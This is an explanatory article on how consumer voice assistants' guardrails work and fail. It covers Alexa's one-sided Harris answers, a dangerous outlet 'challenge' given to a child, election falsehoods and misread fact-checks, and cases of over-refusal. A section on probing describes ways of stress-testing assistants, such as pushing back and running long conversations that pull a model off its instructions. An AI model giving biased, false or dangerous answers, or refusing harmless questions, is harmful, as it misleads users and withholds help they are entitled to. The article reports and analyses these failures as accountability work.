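# What Probing Questions Reveal About the Guardrails of Consumer Voice Assistants

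## What is a voice assistant's guardrail, and what counts as a failure?

A voice assistant is a consumer product that answers spoken questions aloud. Examples include smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, phone assistants such as Apple's Siri, ChatGPT's voice mode, and talking toys. People often use them to set timers, play songs or check the weather, but some users, including young children, also ask about elections, drugs or wars.

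The makers of voice assistants have rules about what their products may answer. A guardrail is any part of the system that helps keep answers within those rules. A spoken question passes through several stages between the microphone and the loudspeaker, and guardrails can sit at most of them. Explaining why an assistant gave a forbidden answer therefore requires finding the stage that let it through.

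### The path of a spoken question

Suppose a parent asks Alexa, Amazon's assistant, to recommend something to watch with a 12-year-old. Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026), who all work at Amazon, use a similar request as an example in *From Demo to Production*. The paper describes, stage by stage, the video search behind Alexa+, the current version of Alexa. It covers only video search, so it shows how such a system can work but doesn't describe everything Alexa+ does.

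Nothing should happen until the device hears its wake word, such as "Alexa", "Hey Siri" or "Hey Google". The detector can miss the wake word or respond when nobody said it. Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* mentions a setting for how sensitively a speaker responds to "Hey Google". A household that turns it up will have to repeat itself less but will presumably get more unintended starts.

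The device may also try to work out who is speaking, which matters for the child profile, an account setting that marks the speaker as a child and switches some features off. On Google's speakers, children whose voices the household has registered always get filtered answers, and guests get them by default. If the household turns the filter off, a visiting child whose voice isn't registered gets the same answers as an adult. Mehta and colleagues report that Amazon customers rarely switch to a kids profile, so the system has to infer the child's presence from the parent's words, even on an adult's account.

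Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, and sometimes it mishears. The film title *Life is Ruff* comes out as "Life is Rough", or the microphone cuts off before the end of *Catch Me If You Can*. A wrong film is a small nuisance. The trouble is that any guardrail which looks for particular words in the transcript has to work with the same errors. (ChatGPT's current voice models take in sound directly, without this step.)

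Next the system chooses which part of it will produce the answer. In Amazon's video search, a small model labels the words of the request (a title, a person, a genre) and estimates how hard the request is. Simple requests go to a database lookup, which takes 200 to 300 milliseconds. Others go to a looser search by meaning, and the system calls a language model only when neither method gives good enough results. A language model is a program trained on text that composes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by probability. Calling one for every request would be "economic suicide", in the paper's phrase, and too slow for use in a living room.

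The route a question takes also depends on more than its wording. If the language model is slow or overloaded, Amazon's system serves the result of a search it has already run in the background, so the same request could get a different kind of answer at a busy hour than on a quiet morning.

A manual override is a fixed reply, written by employees, that replaces the system's own answer to listed questions. It is the most predictable guardrail but also one of the narrowest, because somebody has to foresee each question, and a question that is rephrased or misheard may not match the list.

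A retrieved answer comes from a web page or a database and not from the model alone. Here the guardrail lies in which sources the maker admits and which results it strikes out. For the parent on the sofa, age ratings and parental controls remove unsuitable films first. The language model then ranks what remains and cannot add a title of its own, which means that it cannot overrule the safety decision. This is about as firm as a guardrail gets, but it depends on having a catalog with age ratings, and there is no such catalog for opinions about a war. Even in video search the results are imperfect. Amazon's team set a standard of zero tolerance for requests where age suitability mattered, and the system scored 0.90 out of 1, up from 0.60 for an earlier version that the team had tuned for speed. (The score grades the ranking of the top five results, with another language model as judge. It does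 not mean that one film in ten was unsuitable.)

When a language model composes the answer, the maker has two further tools: written instructions and safety training. The model receives the instructions along with the user's words, and they cover matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. Amazon (2025) lists instructions as one part of its "experts", the bundles of software that handle particular kinds of task in Alexa+. Safety training is further training that makes a language model less likely to give forbidden answers. Both tools change how likely an answer is, whereas the age filter removes the film from the list.

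Separate filters can check both the user's question and the assistant's answer. OpenAI's safety card for the models behind ChatGPT Voice describes checks on both that run during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it or play a spoken safety message. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation, according to a company statement in Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. Often the user hears a refusal, a reply in which the assistant declines to answer. Speech is harder to take back than text on a screen, since the user may already have heard the first words of a reply when a filter interrupts it.

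### Which assistants run on language models

Smart speakers and phone assistants relied for years on commands, scripts and databases. As of late 2026, the four best-known assistants all run on language models, though not yet for every customer.

Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025. At the launch event, Amazon (2025) said that the system picks a model for each task, either from Amazon's Nova family or from the AI company Anthropic, and draws information from news organizations such as Reuters and the Associated Press. By July 2026, Amazon had opened Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and Canada and offered early access in eight more countries.

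Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. Early access began in the United States on October 28, 2025, according to The Gadgeteer (2026), and Google now lists 20 countries. Households that opt in cannot switch back, and the rest still use the old assistant.

Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, in June. It runs on Apple's language models, partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, and The New Indian Express' *Apple's new Siri AI* adds that the design includes Google's Gemini models. Apple released it on September 14 and added languages on October 26. It needs fairly recent hardware, which for phones means an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Apple said in June that the initial release would exclude iPhones in the European Union and all devices in China.

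ChatGPT has used language models from the start. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a new voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a second model. The second model has its own safety training, so one conversation can reflect the training of both. Paying subscribers and free users also get different versions of GPT-Live.

All this makes a brand name a poor description of a system. "Siri" on an iPhone 14 and "Siri" on an iPhone 17 are different programs, and a complaint about either is hard to assess without knowing the device, the date and the country.

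### Four kinds of failure

People use "the guardrails failed" for several different things, and it takes different information to establish each of them.

An answer is off-policy if the maker's own stated rules forbid it, so a shocking answer is not necessarily a failure. For example, Amazon offers an optional "Sassy" style for Alexa+. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode*, the style may include explicit language, but Amazon still rules out explicit sexual content, hate speech, illegal activity, self-harm content and targeted personal attacks. Amazon also makes the style unavailable when Amazon Kids, its child profile, is on. Alexa may therefore swear when talking to an adult in the Sassy style, but if it swore in that style with Amazon Kids on, a guardrail would have failed.

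The opposite mistake is over-refusal, declining a question that the rules allow. A maker can always reduce off-policy answers by refusing more questions, so counting only off-policy answers can make a useless assistant look safe.

An assistant is inconsistent when its answers differ in substance but the questions don't differ in any way that should matter. Such answers can suggest bias even if neither breaks a rule, as when an assistant declines to rank one country's beaches but praises its neighbor's. Some inconsistency comes from the technology itself. Mehta and colleagues tested whether models labeled film requests the same way across repeated runs and paraphrases. A large general-purpose language model did so 94.6% of the time and a small specialized one 99.5%. The large model sometimes labeled "Marvel" as a title instead of a franchise. These figures come from the company that built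 the system, and they measure the consistency of labels, not opinions. But a different label can send a request to a different handler, which may give a different answer.

A false answer is one that is untrue, even if the assistant's rules allow it. Language models can produce fluent falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations. According to Engadget's *Amazon's AI lead says technical issues are holding back Alexa AI*, Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, said before the launch of Alexa+ that hallucinations had to be "close to zero" and that the whole industry had yet to solve the problem. But an assistant can also be wrong without using a language model. A customer who misremembers *Jurassic World Rebirth* as "Jurassic Park Rebirth" may get a different, real film from an exact-match lookup, and nothing in the system flags the mistake. The lookup will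 probably return the same wrong film the next time, so consistent answers can still be false.

The last kind of failure is a feature that starts when nobody asked for it. The words may be harmless, but the timing is wrong. Older voice systems waited for silence before they replied, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could mistake a short pause or a background noise for the end of the speaker's turn. Uberti and Malkani, two of the company's engineers, describe the small "turn detectors" that made this guess. GPT-Live has removed these detectors from the audio path. In a false wake-up, which is more startling, a smart speaker mistakes a phrase on television for its wake word and begins to talk in an empty room. Establishing what happened requires knowing what the microphone picked up beforehand, and the person who reports the incident rarely knows this.

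### Four ways of probing

Probing means asking questions in order to see what the guardrails do. It need not involve technical skill or an elaborate trick.

The simplest way to tell a manual override from a language model's reply is to repeat the question. An override gives the same words every time, while a language model tends to vary its phrasing, so ten identical replies hint at a script. Repetition also reveals answers that appear only occasionally.

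Researchers can test for equal treatment by asking a voice assistant two questions that are identical except for one term, such as the name of a religion or a political party. If the answers differ, the term may be the reason, but answers can also vary this much when the same question is repeated. Researchers need to ask both questions several times to distinguish between these explanations.

A user can also push back by disputing the answer, asking "are you sure?", or repeating the question after a refusal. This changes the pressure on the assistant but not the facts. An off-policy answer on the fifth push is still off-policy, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer will hear than one on the first try.

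A user can also keep a conversation going for a long time. A language model works from the conversation so far as well as the latest question, so each exchange adds material that can pull the next answer away from the maker's instructions. Long conversations were awkward when every question needed a wake word. Now Google's speakers can keep listening for a few seconds after an answer, and MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Siri AI' at WWDC 2026* (2026) describes a Siri that holds conversations over many turns. Because makers now advertise long conversations, it is hard to dismiss a failure in the fortieth minute as misuse.

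### How much a report proves

One person's account is the weakest evidence, because people mishear, forget their exact question and leave out what they said before it. The makers' records can help. Google lets users review past commands and questions, and Apple's new Siri app keeps past conversations.

A recording captures the words of the answer, but it may omit the earlier conversation, the personality style the owner had chosen, or something the owner had told Alexa+ to remember. People can also edit recordings.

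If other people get the same result on their own devices and accounts, that removes most of these doubts. A failure to replicate is much weaker evidence, because answers vary from one try to the next and the maker may have fixed the fault since the first test.

If a company confirms that its assistant gave a reported answer, that is normally enough to establish that it did. The company's explanation deserves more caution, since the company chooses what to disclose and has a reputation to protect. Confirmation may also become harder to get. Apple says it neither stores nor can see the personal data in requests its Private Cloud Compute servers handle, so it would presumably have to reproduce a strange answer before it could confirm it.

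Internal documents rank highest because they can show the cause of a failure, including which list an employee edited, which filter was off, and who knew. But they are rare, and without them an outsider usually has to infer the faulty stage from the pattern of answers.

A genuine viral clip of a voice assistant breaking its rules shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is, because people rarely film and share unremarkable answers. Amazon reports more than 600 million Alexa devices. If each took one question a day and one answer in ten million broke the rules, there would be 60 forbidden answers a day, enough for a steady supply of clips. If one in ten thousand did, there would be 60,000 a day, yet someone scrolling through a phone might see the same few clips. Telling these cases apart requires the failure rate, which is the share of tries at a given question, under stated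 conditions, that produce a forbidden answer. A clip can't provide that rate because it records one failure without the number of tries.

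## Why did Alexa give reasons to vote for Harris but not for Trump?

On September 3, 2024, nine weeks before the U.S. presidential election, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking her Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa declined to answer. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa gave reasons to vote for her. The video soon had millions of views.

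Outsiders have more evidence about what caused Alexa's answers here than they do for most clips of this kind. Other people reproduced the result, Amazon admitted it, and Washington Post reporters obtained some of the company's internal documents, which they described two days later in *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024). (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.) The assistant in the video was the older Alexa, from before Alexa+, which still ran largely on scripts and lookups.

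### What Alexa said

When asked for reasons to vote for Trump, Alexa replied that it couldn't promote any particular party or candidate. In response to the same question about Harris, it called her "a strong candidate with a proven track record", noted that she was the first female vice president, and praised her commitment to progressive ideals.

The questions differed only in the name, so the answers were inconsistent. The Harris answer also violated Amazon's policy, though this was less obvious at first because Amazon had said little publicly about its rules. Amazon's post about the 2020 race, *Alexa tell me about the election*, said the company wanted Alexa to be a "helpful, unbiased source", which is more an aspiration than a rule. After the video, Amazon wouldn't tell the Post whether Alexa was allowed to answer questions about politics at all. It told staff of the House Judiciary Committee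 more in a briefing. According to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, which relies on an unnamed person familiar with the briefing, Amazon said its policy aims to prevent bias for or against any party or candidate, and conceded that "we did not meet that bar in this incident."

At first there was some doubt about whether the video was genuine. The Washington Examiner's *Why some Republicans think Amazon Alexa is a 'politically biased hack'* reported that Charlie Kirk, an activist and Trump ally, called Alexa "a politically biased hack" but added "If this is real". Other owners asked their own devices the same questions and posted similar results. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* also found the gap when its reporters tested two small speakers, the Echo Dot and the Echo Pop. AllSides (2024), a company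 that rates the political leaning of news outlets, confirmed the gap too, though not every time. It also noted cases where Alexa refused to give reasons for either candidate and cases where it gave reasons for both.

Alexa's answers about Harris varied, which suggests that they came from a language model rather than a script. Several began with the same phrase about "many reasons" but then gave different ones. One cited the obstacles she had overcome as a woman of color, and another cited her plan to address racial injustice. When a tester dropped "should I" from the question, Alexa described Harris as a former prosecutor who would be tough on crime.

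The Echo Show, which has a screen, gave different answers again. Asked about Trump, it cited the Associated Press as saying that the 2020 election would take place on November 3. Asked about Harris, it said it didn't know who would win in Alaska and listed the candidates. When the tester pointed out that nobody had mentioned Alaska, Alexa said it appreciated the correction and repeated the answer word for word.

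These look like retrieved answers. The Post reported that the Echo Show's list of candidates included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had dropped out in August. An Amazon employee noticed the same mistake while looking into the viral video, and according to the internal documents, it did not come from the language model. So the Echo Show was probably sending election questions to a different part of the system, although it's unclear why the type of speaker should matter.

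Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video's appearance and had a manual override in place for Harris within two, according to Fox Business' source. Three days later, *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump*, a fact check by VERIFY, tested several Echo devices and got the same refusal for both names.

### Two accounts of the cause

The Post traced the answer to Info LLM ("LLM" apparently stands for "large language model"), a component Amazon had added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. The component seems to have helped at first, since the documents record fewer errors on political questions afterward.

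The account from the House briefing came out in late October, according to the press log in the OECD's *Amazon Alexa's Political Bias Controversy* (2024). In that account, Amazon's information team had written manual overrides, which gave fixed replies to people who asked why they should vote for Trump or for Joe Biden. After Biden withdrew on July 21 and Harris entered the race, nobody wrote an override for her because very few users were asking about her. The Register's *Alexa endorses Kamala Harris, refuses to talk about Trump* (2024) had come close to this explanation in early September, when it joked that someone at Amazon might have forgotten to switch the Biden settings over to Harris.

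The two accounts are compatible. The question about Trump matched an entry on the override list, so the user heard the fixed reply. The question about Harris matched no entry, so no override stopped it from reaching Info LLM, which wrote the praise.

Without Info LLM, Alexa would presumably have answered the Harris question as it did on the Echo Show, with something stale or irrelevant. An answer about Alaska is useless but hard to call propaganda. Once Alexa could reply fluently to almost anything, every omission from the list mattered more. Amazon could therefore have reduced the number of wrong political answers while making an embarrassing one more likely.

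The Post worked from internal documents. The account of the overrides is less well supported, because it is Amazon's own explanation, passed on by one unnamed person. But Amazon gave that explanation to investigators who had already subpoenaed the company over its treatment of political content, so making it up would have carried some risk.

If a single fixed reply blocked the Trump question, Fox's reporters should have heard the same refusal each time, but they heard three versions. An employee seems unlikely to have written the one in which Alexa added that it had no ability to provide information about U.S. government policies and that this was the government's responsibility.

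Amazon may simply have had several scripted refusals. The Post also heard more than one refusal after the fix, including a line about how bots shouldn't influence elections. But some of the Trump refusals may have come from the language model itself, or from a filter on its answers, a possibility AllSides mentions. In that case, some part of the system other than the list was treating the two names differently, which would be worse for Amazon than a forgotten entry. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

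### What a list ordered by traffic leaves out

According to Fox Business' source, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times between July 21 and September 2 and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times, a ratio of about 62 to 1.

Given these numbers, leaving Harris off the list was understandable. Somebody has to write each override, and an employee with limited time will intercept far more questions by starting with the common ones. A question asked five times a day across all Alexa devices would be a low priority.

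The difficulty is that questions below the point where the employee stops go to the language model, the least predictable part of the system. The more thoroughly a company covers its common political questions, the more the model's share consists of rare ones, which staff are least likely to have read or tried out.

Traffic is also a poor guide to what users will ask next. Harris had been a candidate for only six weeks, and interest in her was bound to grow, while one of the two people on the list was no longer running. A viral video can change the numbers within hours. If three million people saw the clip and one in a thousand tried the question at home, Alexa would receive 3,000 requests, 13 times as many as in the previous six weeks.

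Counting requests one question at a time has another drawback, because it doesn't measure whether Alexa treats comparable questions fairly. Alexa's answers were one-sided because Amazon's list of overrides covered Trump but not Harris. With no overrides, Alexa might have offered reasons for both candidates, and with one for each, it would have declined on both. Taken alone, the Trump override worked as intended, but it also made the answer about Harris look like an endorsement.

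A company can avoid leaving out a candidate's name by writing a rule that covers the whole subject. PhoneArena's *When it comes to the election, Siri, Alexa, and Gemini were outclassed* (2024) asked other assistants whom to vote for. Google's Gemini said it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now", and Siri said that only the user could decide. A rule as broad as Google's doesn't need updating when a candidate drops out, but it presumably also blocks harmless questions about a politician's career. PhoneArena preferred Grok, the chatbot on X, which gave reasons to vote for each candidate. AllSides would have accepted either approach if Amazon had applied it to every candidate.

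### The charge of deliberate bias

Steven Cheung, a Trump campaign spokesman, immediately accused Amazon of "BIG TECH ELECTION INTERFERENCE!" Jason Miller, a senior Trump adviser, put the word "error" in quotation marks and compared the episode to the suppression of a news story about Biden's son. AOL's *Amazon accused of bias after Alexa gives users reasons to vote* reports that one Alexa owner filmed herself smashing her device with a sledgehammer.

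The next day Senator Lindsey Graham (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He called the exchange "exhibit A" for conservatives who believe that technology companies favor liberal causes, and said the answers suggested that Amazon's technology was interfering in the election. He cited only Fox's report. Later that month Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, sent Jassy questions, summarized in Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*, about how long the error had lasted, how Amazon had generated the text about Harris, and whether the company had been in touch with the executive branch about it.

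Amazon's reply hardly varied: "This was an error that was quickly fixed." It added that Alexa has no political opinions.

Two different accusations are mixed up here: that people at Amazon meant to help Harris, and that Alexa's language model was biased toward her, whatever anyone intended.

There is little evidence that Amazon intended to favor Harris. If the briefing account is right, Amazon had been blocking reasons to vote for Biden, the Democrats' expected nominee, just as it blocked reasons to vote for Trump. That would be a strange policy for a company trying to help the Democrats. The Post's documents show engineers scrambling to find out what had gone wrong, which suggests that the result wasn't planned. The varied wording of the Harris answers also suggests that nobody wrote them in advance. It would have been an ineffective way to sway voters, because Alexa can't have given the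 answer more than 225 times in the six weeks before the video. Far more people heard it from the critics' posts. AllSides also found no evidence of intent. Amazon was still careless, since anybody following the news in July knew that there was a new candidate.

The viral pair of questions can't show whether the model leaned toward Harris. A tester would need the model's answers to both questions, but the model answered only the one about Harris, and a script probably answered the one about Trump. Nobody outside Amazon knows how Info LLM would have responded if the Trump question had reached it. It might have produced an equally favorable list of reasons.

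Alexa's answer to a third question gave critics a stronger case. A post with nearly three million views showed a user asking, "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?" Alexa cited "several reasons", including concerns about his stance on immigration. It had now given reasons to vote for Harris and reasons not to vote for Trump, both of which favored Harris. An Amazon worker flagged the post, and staff blocked that answer too.

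This looks more like a political lean, but the list of questions suggests another explanation. Amazon had written its override for people who wanted reasons to vote for Trump, and it apparently didn't catch the question about reasons not to vote for him, just as it didn't catch the one about Harris. The Post reports no answer to the remaining question, "Why should I not vote for Kamala Harris?" If Alexa would have criticized her just as readily, the model was going along with whatever the question assumed. A question that begins "Why should I" assumes there are reasons, and language models often accept that premise and supply some.

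Info LLM could still have leaned left, as other language models have. The *Washington Post* put political questions to six newer models and recorded whether each answer argued for one side or both, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent. These figures don't show whether Info LLM, a different model from 2023, leaned left, but the test could have detected a lean in either direction because the models answered every question themselves.

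*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, made a more careful comparison just before the 2026 midterm elections. In the study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice under each setting let the researchers account for ordinary variation between answers. Two AI judges scored the slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it. In these preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small amount. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so most of the slant lay in what the answers emphasized. An effect that small would never have been visible in a viral clip.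 The difference between Alexa's two answers was very large, but it is weak evidence about the model's politics.

### Would Amazon have found the error itself?

In an email to the Post, Cheung made the narrower claim that Amazon would not have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media.

Amazon told The Register that it has teams continuously auditing its systems for content that breaks its policies. Those teams had six weeks to notice the Harris answer, but by Amazon's account the company learned of it only after the video went up. The Kennedy mistake was found only because an employee was already looking into something else. Journalists reported in 2023 that Alexa was repeating false claims about the 2020 election.

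An audit done in good faith could have missed the problem. Amazon doesn't say how it picks the answers it reviews. If staff had read a random one in every thousand, there was about an 80 percent chance that they would have seen none of the 225 Harris requests. At one in a hundred, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Even a reviewer who saw the Harris answer alone might have considered it an unobjectionable, polite summary of a politician's strengths. It became a scandal because Alexa refused the same request about Trump, and a reviewer would have had to think of asking both questions to notice the difference.

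In Amazon's favor, the election was still two months away. Questions about Harris would have become more common, and she would probably have eventually qualified for an override under the company's own system. So no one can prove Cheung's flat "no". But Amazon hadn't found the error by September 3, and finding it required no technical skill, only asking the question again with the other candidate's name.

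Amazon apologized at the House briefing and said it had since audited the system and expanded its overrides from presidential candidates to all candidates and a number of other election-related prompts. That closes the gap the video exposed, and probably many like it, as long as someone keeps the list of overrides up to date.

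## Why has Alexa repeated false or dangerous claims from other sources?

A language model apparently composed Alexa's praise of Harris, but many of Alexa's other bad answers were sentences it found on web pages and read aloud. The writers had a different purpose, and sometimes they were arguing the opposite of what Alexa said.

### From a web page to one spoken sentence

Outsiders know only roughly how the older Alexa retrieved answers. Automated systems searched Amazon's own data, material from licensed providers, sites such as Wikipedia, and answers contributed by customers, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023). XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play* explains that if Alexa had no answer of its own, it searched the web, reportedly through Microsoft's Bing.

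The system then had to choose a passage, which search software generally does by estimating how closely each one matches the question. A false passage can match as well as a true one, and it may match better because people who have heard a rumor tend to repeat its wording when they ask about it.

An 800-word article takes about five minutes to read aloud, so Alexa then read only a sentence or two and dropped the rest, including the headline, the date and any sentence beginning with "but". For example, a cooking site's article about ways to ruin a cast-iron pan might say in its second paragraph, "The method is simple: leave the pan in the dishwasher overnight." Someone who asks for a simple way to clean a pan could hear only that sentence, quoted accurately but presented as advice when the writer meant it as a warning.

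Finally, Alexa spoke the sentence, often after naming the website. On a screen, the user could have seen the headline or compared other results, but a listener hears only one answer. The Washington Post cites researchers at King's College London who found that people trust voice assistants more because of their humanlike qualities. The researchers also thought that customers might mistake a third party's claim for the technology company's own.

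### The coin and the power socket

In December 2021, a 10-year-old girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were stuck indoors by bad weather and doing physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube. When the girl asked Alexa for another challenge, it suggested one it had found on the web, involving a coin and a live power socket, which can cause electric shocks and fires. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, Livdahl yelled "No, Alexa, no!" She said afterward that her daughter was too smart to try it.

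The stunt came from a January 2020 news article about a TikTok craze. Infopackets' *Alexa Tells Child to Play With Power Outlet* describes the article as a warning to parents and says that Alexa took a line from its second paragraph. A writer who warns parents about a stunt has to describe it, and the shortest way is to give the steps. This writer did so in a sentence that began "The challenge is simple". The girl had asked for "a challenge to do", so the sentence was an excellent match on wording alone.

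That explanation may be incomplete. When XDA Developers searched Bing for the girl's question, other articles and videos ranked first, and it is unclear why Alexa used this one.

Safety training could not have changed the sentence, because it affects what a language model writes, and a journalist wrote this one. Taking the sentence out of context created the problem, but Amazon could still have caught it by checking the answer before Alexa gave it. The instruction was plainly dangerous, so a filter for household hazards or a safety-trained model reviewing the reply would have had a good chance of stopping it.

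Amazon told the BBC that it "took swift action to fix" the error and had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations. Afterward, Alexa answered the girl's question with a generic error message. This was safe, but a child who wanted a harmless challenge, such as ten star jumps, got no answer either.

### False answers about the 2020 election

In October 2023, reporters from The Washington Post asked Alexa about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won. Alexa called the election "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud" and cited Rumble, a video service popular with conservatives. In another answer, it cited Substack, a newsletter service, for claims about irregularities in large cities. It also said that Trump had won Pennsylvania, which he lost, and attributed the claim to "an Alexa answers contributor", apparently another customer.

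Quoting out of context probably wasn't the problem this time. As far as anyone can tell, the people who made these claims meant them, and the mistake was letting Alexa use them at all. Almost anyone can publish on Rumble or Substack, so a listener who hears either name learns little about who is making the claim.

Alexa answered correctly when the questions were worded differently. When asked who won, it named Biden and cited Reuters. When asked whether the results were fraudulent, it cited CNN and said there was no evidence of widespread fraud. Since that question also raised the subject of fraud, leading questions alone do not seem to explain the false answers.

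Amazon said that Alexa works with "credible sources" during elections, naming Reuters, Ballotpedia and RealClearPolitics, but it declined to explain why answers about 2020 came from unvetted ones. Amazon may have chosen sources carefully for live election news but not for arguments about a race three years earlier. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who studies bias in technology, offered the Post two other guesses. Developers may have alternated between popular sources on the left and the right for balance, although these vary greatly in quality. Or Amazon may have neglected the old Alexa while it worked on the new one.

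The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* also attributed the problem to sources, not to Amazon's planned move to language models. The Post's comparisons support this. ChatGPT firmly rejected the claim of a stolen election, so a language model might well have helped. But a better source was enough for Google Home, which cited a local television station's report that even Trump's own attorney general said the election wasn't stolen.

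After the Post contacted Amazon, Alexa declined to answer the questions the reporters had flagged. Other questions still led it to say there had been fraud.

The Washington Post tried again in June 2024 and published the results in *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots cant say who won the 2020 election* (2024). Alexa sometimes said correctly that Biden had won. Several other times it replied that Trump was the front-runner for the Republican nomination at 89.3 percent, citing RealClearPolitics. When asked whether Trump had won in 2020, it once cited Reuters on his 2024 victory over Ron DeSantis in Iowa.

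Both of those sources were on the list of credible ones that Amazon had given the Post the year before, and the Iowa result was real, but it was the answer to a different question. Vetting sources therefore hadn't stopped Alexa from choosing the wrong passage. Safety training does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because a primary result isn't unsafe. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot avoided such mistakes by refusing to say who had won, which the companies said was deliberate, but withholding the answer is a major drawback when the fact is no longer in serious doubt.

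### Fact-checks without the verdict

The best evidence about how Alexa excerpts its sources comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization. In October 2024, a reader reported that Alexa had blamed recent sightings of the Northern Lights on HAARP, a research facility in Alaska, and had named Full Fact as the source. Full Fact had published that claim to debunk it.

Full Fact's staff tried other questions and found four more wrong answers that Alexa attributed to Full Fact. In one, Alexa said the British prime minister had announced a diplomatic boycott of Israel. In another, it said members of Parliament could claim £50 for a breakfast. Alexa did answer one question correctly, quoting Full Fact as saying that the painkiller Nurofen does not contain graphene oxide.

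Full Fact's articles usually open with two boxes, the first summarizing the claim and the second giving the verdict. Alexa had apparently read out only the first. Google Assistant made the same mistake about the Northern Lights when the staff asked it specifically for Full Fact's answer, so the problem wasn't limited to Amazon. The mistake looks avoidable, because Full Fact labels its claims and verdicts with ClaimReview, a web standard that lets software tell them apart. But Full Fact didn't know how Amazon's software read its pages, or whether it used the labels.

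Amazon said it was working on the problem, and the original questions soon stopped producing errors. The following week the staff asked new questions. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) lists five more false answers, four credited to the Australian Associated Press and one to VERA Files, a fact-checking site in the Philippines. Alexa said, for example, that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists.

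Two further answers came from sites that don't specialize in fact-checking. Alexa falsely said that Anthony Fauci, the American infectious disease expert, had a family connection to the sex trafficker Ghislaine Maxwell, although the entertainment site it cited had called the claim incorrect. It also said that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its store. That answer may have come from a 2018 article that was accurate when it appeared, but Alexa left out the date.

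These two rounds produced 12 wrong or misleading answers. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so the failure rate is unknown, but many questions in the second round drew an accurate answer or none. The staff also chose subjects on which false claims were circulating, so even a known rate would not apply to ordinary questions. Amazon's statement that Alexa had given the second set of answers "a very small number of times" doesn't provide a rate either.

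Amazon said its systems had "pulled out of context" passages from their sources, including fact-checking sites that post inaccurate claims to debunk them. This broadly confirms Full Fact's guess. The company said it had fixed the reported answers and was working on similar ones, but the one about Fauci was still wrong on October 28. Three days later, editors at VERA Files found that Alexa no longer answered the question that had produced a false claim in their name. They then asked whether *The Simpsons* had predicted the mpox outbreak, and Alexa said yes, citing the news site Rappler and a blogging platform. Amazon was removing the answers people complained about, but the process behind them still made the same sort of mistake.

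Safety training would have done little to prevent this error. A false sentence about the price of a politician's breakfast contains nothing that a model would learn to treat as dangerous, and it reads exactly like a true one without the correction, which was in the next box.

### What has changed with Alexa+

The language models in Alexa+ can in principle read the verdict along with the claim and include both in one answer. Amazon's engineers also rely on grounding, which ties an answer to material the system has retrieved. In the video-search paper by Mehta and colleagues, grounding keeps the model from inventing a film title.

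This works for films because checking the catalog is enough to establish whether Amazon has a title, whereas finding a claim on a web page doesn't establish that it is true. Every false answer that Full Fact traced to a web page was already grounded in this sense. Grounding protects against invented answers, but someone still has to choose the sources and keep the context.

To avoid bad matches, the system in the paper searches by meaning when a factual search fails. It never falls back on matching words alone, because that returns "confident garbage". Alexa's reply to the 10-year-old looks much like that, though nobody has shown which method produced it.

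Amazon has also changed how it looks for mistakes, at least in video search. An average weighted by traffic hides failures on rare questions, so the team built test sets around types of difficulty, such as misheard or misremembered titles, and gave the rare types extra weight. On the ranking score used in the age-suitability test, results rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for misheard titles and from 0.58 to 0.65 for misremembered ones. (On the standard formula, if only one film fits and it comes second, the score is 0.63.) Both results are still below the team's own standard of "near-perfect".

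To check the language model that did the grading, the team compared its grades with those of three human experts on 281 queries. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.88, so the model seems about as reliable as a person at judging relevance. But a relevant answer can still be false. The sentence about HAARP was highly relevant to a question about the Northern Lights, and it could have received full marks on a test like this one.

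In one encouraging result, Alexa+ declined every time NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tried to get it to repeat a falsehood (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, *Risky AI*, 2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* adds that NewsGuard tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims, each in a neutral question, a leading question and a request for a radio script. ChatGPT repeated the falsehoods 22 percent of the time and Gemini 23 percent.

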